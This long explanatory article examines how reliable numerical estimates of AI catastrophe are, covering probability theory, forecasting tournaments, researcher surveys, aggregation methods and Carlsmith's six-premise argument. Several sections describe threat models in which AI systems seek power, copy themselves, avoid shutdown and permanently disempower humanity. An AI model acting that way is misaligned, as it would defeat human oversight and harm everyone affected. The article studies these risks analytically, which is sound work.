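# How Far Quantified Estimates of AI Risk Can Be Trusted

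## What does a probability of AI harm mean?

A quantified estimate of AI risk is a number that someone attaches to a harm that AI might cause or make worse. Researchers, forecasters, safety engineers and AI companies all produce these estimates. Some concern ordinary losses, such as the money that criminals steal with the help of AI, and others concern the death of every human being. The estimates have begun to matter outside research too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model the large-scale risks of their systems. How far anyone should trust a given number depends a good deal on what kind of number it is, but people often quote different kinds side by side as though they measured the same thing.

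In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The result is a list, and each line gives a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. Touzet and colleagues apply this engineering definition to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

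Many people shorten the list to a single figure by multiplying probability by damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives this version first and notes that the result has a unit, such as euros per year. But a 10% yearly chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing €1 billion both come to €100,000 a year, even though an insurer or a government would prepare for them very differently. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

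Kaplan and Garrick also add a line to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of a well-known study of reactor accidents had complained that no such list could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst can estimate the extra line like any other, starting from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of operation so far. There is much less such evidence for AI, because the record is short and many of the systems that worry people most have not been built yet.

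### Event, period and conditions

Arguments about AI use different kinds of quantities, such as the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the losses from AI-assisted cybercrime in one year, and a rate of one harmful output per million requests to a chatbot. The extinction figure is the probability of an event that can happen at most once. The cybercrime figure is a sum of money, and hardly anyone doubts that there will be some losses, but their size is uncertain. The chatbot figure is a rate of bad outputs, which may or may not hurt anybody. At a hypothetical ten million requests a day, there would be ten bad outputs a day, and the damage would depend on who receives them and what those people can do next. Touzet and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests of what AI systems can do. They say developers have tended to publish capability scores alone, though a score is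 only an input to a risk estimate.

A probability of harm depends as much on the period it covers as on the event it describes. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year, while a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year.

A probability of AI harm also depends on the conditions it assumes. In 2019 the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI would cause a significant risk of harm at 60 to 70% with no effort on AI safety, 30 to 40% with a middling effort, and 10 to 20% with a best-case effort. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a collection of published estimates, includes all three figures. If the condition is left out, Gleave's estimate could be quoted as almost anything from 10 to 70%.

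People often quote P(doom), the best-known number in the field, without saying what event it refers to, over what period, or under what condition. Short for "the probability of doom", it is the informal name for a person's own probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members discuss rationality and AI. It remained a shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among the forum's readers and some AI researchers until it spread in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, began to warn the public about AI. By December the New York Times was introducing P(doom) to its readers as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

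P(doom) came into wider use without an agreed meaning. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the things people mean by it: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do), or that we die soon after someone builds AI far beyond human ability. These outcomes could have very different probabilities. A reader of King's essay added an example of two people who believe nearly the same thing about AI but think they are far apart. One gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future but not necessarily die out. The other gives 5% because he takes "doom" to mean extinction, although he also thinks the loss of control is very likely.

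### Frequencies, models and degrees of belief

Even when the event, period and conditions are fixed, people can arrive at a percentage in very different ways. One is to count, which gives an observed frequency. If a company examines a million logged replies and finds one harmful one, it reports one in a million. This requires no theory, but the result holds only for the set of cases chosen, which statisticians call the reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of one man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the right reference class is far from obvious.

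A probability derived from a model is calculated from inputs and assumptions. Suppose that a safety system has two pumps, that each fails one time in a hundred, and that an accident happens only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is one in 10,000. If a single flood can disable both pumps, so that the backup fails in half the cases where the main pump fails, the probability is one in 200. Each pump's failure rate is the same in both cases, but a different assumption about how the failures are related changes the result fiftyfold. A model's inputs can also be guesses, and the decimals in its output don't show this.

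A subjective probability expresses one person's degree of confidence as a number. Kaplan and Garrick use the word "probability" only in this sense, and they give it a scale that two people can share. The scale is based on a basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. If someone puts the probability of a serious AI accident next year at 0.632, she is exactly as confident of the accident as she would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. She can make that comparison without having seen any earlier accidents.

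Two kinds of uncertainty underlie all of these numbers. Aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains them with a die. If we know that the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six and only the throw is uncertain. If somebody may have loaded the die, we are also uncertain about each face's probability. Uncertainty can also be entirely epistemic. In an example from Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, a coin has already landed under someone's hand, so nothing random remains and "50% heads" describes only what the speaker doesn't know.

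A single percentage doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance, but the difference matters when evidence arrives. Suppose two people each give a 50% probability that a coin will land heads. One has examined the coin and knows it is fair, while the other knows nothing about it and considers every degree of bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the first still answers 50%, but the second, following the ordinary rules of probability, answers 11/12, or about 92%. Some theorists want to distinguish these cases, for instance by replacing the single probability with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI comes mostly from ignorance, because there is little history to draw on, outsiders have limited access to the systems, and developers train the models on data rather than designing each internal part,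 so even they cannot fully explain the results. If they are right, we should expect estimates of AI risk to change considerably as evidence comes in.

### Betting on something that happens once

Observed frequency is a poor definition of probability for an event that can happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The usual solution, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made famous, is to define probability through betting. My probability for an event is the price at which I would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If my probability is 10%, a ticket that pays £100 is worth £10 to me.

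Treating probabilities as betting prices limits which combinations of probabilities a person can sensibly give. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the first hospital shutdown caused by an AI-written virus comes in the first half of next year, 10% that it comes in the second half, and only 15% that it comes at some point in the year. An opponent could then sell her a £100 ticket on each half for £10 each, and buy a £100 ticket on the whole year from her for £15. She has paid £20 and received £15. If the shutdown comes that year, she collects £100 on one ticket and owes £100 on another; if it doesn't, nobody owes anything. She loses £5 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a theorem shows that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability.

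The price someone pays for a real bet on human extinction should not be used to infer how likely they think it is, because they could not spend the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can instead ask which odds a person regards as fair, whether or not she would ever place the bet, or go back to the basket of coupons.

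Consistency also rules out very little. A person can be consistent whether they put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 99% or 0.01%. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a stricter standard. They thought two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability, a strong claim that many philosophers of probability reject. AI experts with much the same published evidence give very different numbers, and the betting argument alone cannot show which of them is wrong.

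### Scoring a forecast

We can judge someone's probabilities only by comparing them with what happens. One test is calibration, where about 10% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance should occur. This test needs many forecasts, and it is not enough by itself. Suppose one of ten possible incidents takes place. A forecaster who gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which one to prepare for. Another forecaster, who gave 80% to the incident that took place and 5% to each of the rest, is less well calibrated, but her forecasts were more useful because they identified the likeliest incident.

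Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here are both scores for 10% and 1% forecasts of the same harm.

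| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no harm | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 10% | harm | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | no harm | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | harm | 0.9801 | 4.605 |

If the harm does not occur, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores slightly better than one who gave it 10%, under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. If the harm does occur, the 1% forecaster scores worse under both, and receives twice the penalty under the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty never goes above 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

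Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecaster is better, though. If no catastrophe occurs, both the 10% forecaster and the 1% forecaster will have thought that the most likely result, and a gap of about 0.01 between their Brier scores is a poor reason to prefer one of them. Over many similar questions, the 1% forecaster would have the better Brier score if such harms occurred less than 5.5% of the time, and the 10% forecaster would if they occurred more often. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

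### Where the numbers come from, and the quarrel over them

There are four main ways to estimate a probability of AI harm. The simplest is to ask people, either in a survey or through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing numerical judgements from specialists. Some studies also ask superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. A second way is to break the route to catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Third, engineers can model how an accident or an attack would unfold, using statistics, test results and expert opinion. Fourth, developers can test the AI system itself repeatedly and count how often it does something harmful. Asking people yields subjective probabilities, testing yields frequencies, and the other two methods yield derived probabilities, which often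 rest on judgement.

People who defend putting numbers on risk say that it makes judgements checkable. Paté-Cornell objects to adjectives like "small" because they give no rational way to compare two risks when there is money to deal with only one, and because they tend to hide when one failure makes another more likely. Kaplan and Garrick answer the complaint that there is too little data by saying that probability is meant for exactly that situation.

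Critics say that the numbers are disguised guesses. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* summarises Stirling's (2007) view that a risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. King repeatedly encountered the cruder claim on Twitter that P(doom) is simply made up. He does not object to probabilities, but thinks that people should get used to them on less contentious subjects first.

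The claim that numbers can be checked is strongest for events that recur or will be settled soon, such as a year's losses from cybercrime, and weakest for extinction by 2100, where critics object most. According to AI Impacts, Katja Grace, Joseph Carlsmith, Paul Christiano and several others who have published estimates of this kind have warned that their number was quick and dirty, that they were still working on it, or that it varied from day to day.

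## What numbers do experts and forecasters give, and why do they differ?

People who have thought hard about whether AI will wipe out humanity put the probability anywhere from less than one in a million to more than one in two. Some of that range is real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from how researchers word the question, who answers it, and how the answers are combined into a single number.

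### A tournament on human extinction

The most careful comparison so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and similar subjects. They answered 59 questions over four months. Participants first forecast alone, then conferred within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their numbers.

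A forecast about extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT's organisers therefore paid participants for good forecasts of nearer events, for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for correctly guessing what the others would forecast. Paying for such guesses is known as reciprocal scoring. The guesses can be scored as soon as the tournament ends, but the method rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, even if the group is wrong.

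The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Institute also surveyed members of the public.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 200 times for 2030. The 2030 ratio probably means less than it seems to, because the experts' estimate is one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' is one in a million, and hardly anyone has practice in telling such small chances apart.

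The medians also hide most of the disagreement. Among superforecasters' nonzero estimates for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, so knowing that someone is an AI expert is of rather little help in predicting their estimate.

The definition of the event affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of group. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that "extinction" in the tournament meant a world population below 5,000, while "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 2.13%, nearly six times their figure for extinction. They gave a nuclear catastrophe 4% but extinction from nuclear war only 0.074%, presumably because some people in remote places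 would survive.

Astral Codex Ten also points out that the two groups mostly agreed where there was a clear historical record. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where there is no such record. We should expect this if people rely on their general outlook on the world when data is missing.

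### Why argument did not close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active and despite being offered money to persuade others. When the organisers went back to some of them in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their old estimates.

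One possible reason is that the discussion was too shallow. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a fraction of the participants. He also thought that 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress looked like the hype before earlier disappointments. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century.

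A follow-up survey partly tested this. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. Expectations about AI's power therefore account for some of the gap. Even on that assumption, the median superforecaster gave only a third of the probability that the experts gave without it. The two groups disagreed about where near-term progress would lead, even though they had made almost the same forecasts of how AI would score in 2030 on three standard tests, including one of mathematics.

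*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when a forecast will not come due for decades and they run little risk of public embarrassment. This could apply to either side. The Institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This finding gives only weak support to the low estimates that some readers use it to defend, because people who share the majority's outlook will find the majority's answers easier to guess.

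The Institute then held a longer discussion with fewer people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 participants who disagreed sharply about AI. The "concerned" participants were experts in the field, and most of the "sceptical" ones were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

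The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They considered only questions that would be settled by 2030, and gave their probability of catastrophe under each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with an imaginary participant, Eve, who puts the probability of AI doom at 3%. Eve sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would still say 3% if it happened, so the question is not useful as a crux for her. It would be quite useful for someone at 10% who would go up to 30% if the attack happened and down to about 6% if it did not.

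One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find before 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving even one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point out of twenty. If that is right, both groups could watch the same events until 2030, update their estimates sensibly, and still disagree widely.

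Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about advanced AI. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different views of the risk.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

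Surveys collect shorter answers than tournaments do, from more people. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, whose collection of published estimates includes Gleave's. The group ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it keeps the questions nearly identical so that people can compare the results.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says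 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

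The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months. But people asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from one to the other. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

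These surveys count disempowerment as well as extinction, but the XPT's extinction question excluded disempowerment, so we can't tell from the two medians alone whether the surveyed researchers are more worried than the tournament's experts.

### How wording moves the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its question, and the wording affected the answers. The median probability was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance, but 10% when the question covered only cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version covered only the next hundred years, and its median was 5%, the same as for the first version, which had no time limit.

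Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat, because they present people with extinction and then ask for a number. The survey allows a partial test of this objection because it also included a more neutral question, which asked people to divide their probability for the long-run effects of human-level AI among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On that question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. On the direct questions, the share giving at least 10% was between 41% and 51%, as Felton (2024) reports in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Direct wording seems to raise the answers, but a large minority is worried under the neutral wording too.

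The same researchers are even less consistent about dates. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 instead. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why the difference is so large. Any risk estimate based on an expected date for powerful AI will be affected by that 56-year difference.

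The largest wording effect comes from the Institute's work with the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median probability of a few percent for human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was around one in tens of millions, roughly a million times lower. The second group got both a new scale and examples, so we can't say which had more effect. But percentages do make small probabilities awkward to express. Someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest ordinary number, without meaning that the chance is one in a hundred.

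Nobody has shown that experts' estimates would shift as much as the public's did. Experts are used to numbers, and the XPT's superforecasters were willing to give an estimate of 0.0001%. Still, the public's median of 2% for extinction from AI is not evidence that people hold a settled belief near 2%.

Researchers can also get a high number by choosing a milder event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where people can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carried on as usual. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which could occur without any deaths. The XPT's definition required about 800 million deaths, which helps explain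 why its forecasts sound far less alarming.

### Who answers

Groups can differ because of how people came to join them. This selection bias can easily outweigh everything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are also likely to be worried about it.

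Professional groups select their members in a similar way. Fifty-nine people who were due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of such risks, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments well, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose the work because they found those arguments convincing. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would probably have chosen another career. Even skilled forecasters disagree with each other. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team, put a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) by 2100 at 25%, more than ten times the XPT superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe.

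The estimates that attract the most attention come from individuals at AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from that year. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's figure is a little over 1% a year and Williams's is about 33%, a much wider gap than the one between 10% and 70%.

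Irving spoke in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade openly calls its sample unrepresentative. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, many interviewees came from safety teams, and those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they don't show how many.

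AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who published in a fixed set of places. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The results would have non-response bias if the people who ignored the invitation would have answered differently.

A hypothetical example shows how large such a bias could be. Out of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 25% and 800 put it at 1%, so the true mean is 5.8% and the true median is 1%. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second reply to a survey, it gets 60 answers of 25% and 40 answers of 1%. Its response rate is 10%, the same as in 2024, but it reports a mean of 15.4% and a median of 25%. If both groups had replied at the same rate, the survey would have been roughly right even with few replies, so a low response rate makes bias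 possible but doesn't prove that there is any.

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, suspected this kind of bias. Researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open a survey about it, and only 15% had responded that year. The commenter acknowledged that the organisers had taken steps against non-response bias and had found no sign of it on individual questions. Such checks can show whether people who started the survey skipped a particular question, but they are less informative about people who never opened the email.

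The 2024 survey could also understate researchers' concern. Its organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues where the organisers found addresses. This would bias the results downwards if those researchers are more worried than academics, but the interviews cannot establish that they are.

Averages leave out people who refuse to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors answered between 60% and 80%, while others called the risk low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a further group said far too little is known to make an estimate. Well-known sceptics often refuse too. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of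 modern AI, has given no figure beyond saying that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. If doubters are more likely to refuse, the published numbers will over-represent people who are worried.

Asking language models instead of people does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave to the AI Impacts question. Their median matches the 2024 survey, but the models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of commentary on earlier surveys. The agreement therefore probably reflects the human answers and adds little to them.

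### Turning many opinions into one number

Even with a perfect sample and a perfect question, someone has to combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows that combining dates takes several judgement calls. Combining single probabilities is simpler but still requires a choice.

The same forecasts can produce different headline figures depending on how they are combined. Suppose three people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. Here the odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 3. The cube root of 999 × 99 × 3 is about 66.7, so the combined odds are 1 to 66.7, or a probability of about 1.5%.

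The methods also react differently when one person changes their mind.

| The three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 75% | 25.4% | 1% | 3.0% |

The mean barely changes if the most sceptical person's estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, but it nearly triples if the most worried person's estimate rises from 25% to 75%. The geometric mean of odds falls tenfold in the first case and only doubles in the second. The median doesn't change in either case. A single answer of exactly 0%, which some XPT participants gave, makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever everyone else answers.

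There are arguments for each. If one of the three people is right and we have no idea which, the laws of probability require us to use the mean. That assumption gives the most worried person a one in three chance of being correct, which a sceptic would dispute. The geometric mean of odds takes seriously the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which matters for rare events, but it gives great influence to anyone willing to write down a tiny number. The median protects against careless or extreme answers, and it would also ignore an extreme answer that happened to be well founded. (Dempster's and Yager's rules, which combine Belief and Plausibility rather than single probabilities, raise further choices.)

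Readers often don't know whether a figure is a mean or a median. Felton's article on the 2023 survey calls 5% the mean prediction, although it was the median and the mean was more than three times as high.

The choice between median and mean matters most when a group is split into two camps, as in the Institute's study of concerned and sceptical participants. If eleven people on a panel say 25% and ten say 0.1%, the median is 25%. Replacing one worried member with a sceptic lowers the median to 0.1%, while the mean falls only from about 13% to 12%. However, nobody on the panel gave an estimate close to either mean.

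## Can the probability of catastrophe be calculated by multiplying the steps of an argument?

Someone who multiplies the steps of an argument has to show each step, whereas a survey respondent can answer "5%" without explaining the number. The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It covers one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and then lose control of them.

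The systems Carlsmith has in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power over people could help them. He worries that, because power helps with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal might try to gain power and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

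His argument has six premises. The probability of each is conditional on the premises above it in the table being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last two columns show what the final result would be if only that premise's probability were ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
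|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
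| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. No single ten-point change makes much difference, but small changes in the same direction compound quickly. If we leave the last premise at 95%, lowering all the others by ten points gives 1.8%, and raising them all by ten points gives 12%. Carlsmith tried wider ranges and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

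In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Raising only two of the six probabilities would have been almost enough. If it were certain that people could build such systems and would have strong reasons to, his other four numbers would give 9.9%.

### How a long chain can push the number down

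The main objection to this method is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, named the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky had three mistakes in mind. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't take enough account of the earlier stages having happened. They also forget other ways of reaching the outcome, and they tend to give middling probabilities, which lets anyone who lists enough stages make almost anything look unlikely.

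Harms was answering a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The blogger gave a 90% chance that we build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them with us, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI is then capable of defeating us.

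Updating on earlier stages is harder than it sounds. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: developers lose control of an AI, the AI does great damage, and everyone else fails to contain it. Suppose also that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true probability is 36.5%, the average of 72.9% in the hard case and 0.1% in the easy one. Losing control is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the probability of great damage should then be 82%. If great damage also occurs, the probability that containment fails should be 89%.

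Carlsmith tried to allow for this problem. He writes, for example, that the chance of very damaging failures goes up a lot once we assume that people have strong incentives to build these systems and that safe ones are much harder to build. Whether 65% is high enough is a matter of judgement that multiplication can't settle.

The habit of giving middling answers distorts an estimate most when there are many stages. Someone who says 80% at every stage gets 33% with five stages and 11% with ten, even though dividing an argument into more stages doesn't make the event less likely. Harms shows that the same habit can also exaggerate the risk. If humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and we casually give it a 99% chance each year, we get a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The habit therefore makes whichever outcome has the long list of requirements seem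 too unlikely.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and got about 5% again. He also wrote versions that list the ways things could go well, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This agreement is only weak reassurance, because he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

Routes to catastrophe that an argument leaves out are easier to deal with, because an author can acknowledge them. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI before 2070, since somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from people deliberately misusing AI at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment, so quoting the 2.6% as his total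 would greatly understate the risk he sees.

### How a good story can push it up

Describing an outcome as a series of steps can also make it seem more likely than it is. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler claim it contains. A reader who can picture each stage of an AI takeover may forget that they all have to happen. The higher median for loss of control in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was probably an example of this fallacy.

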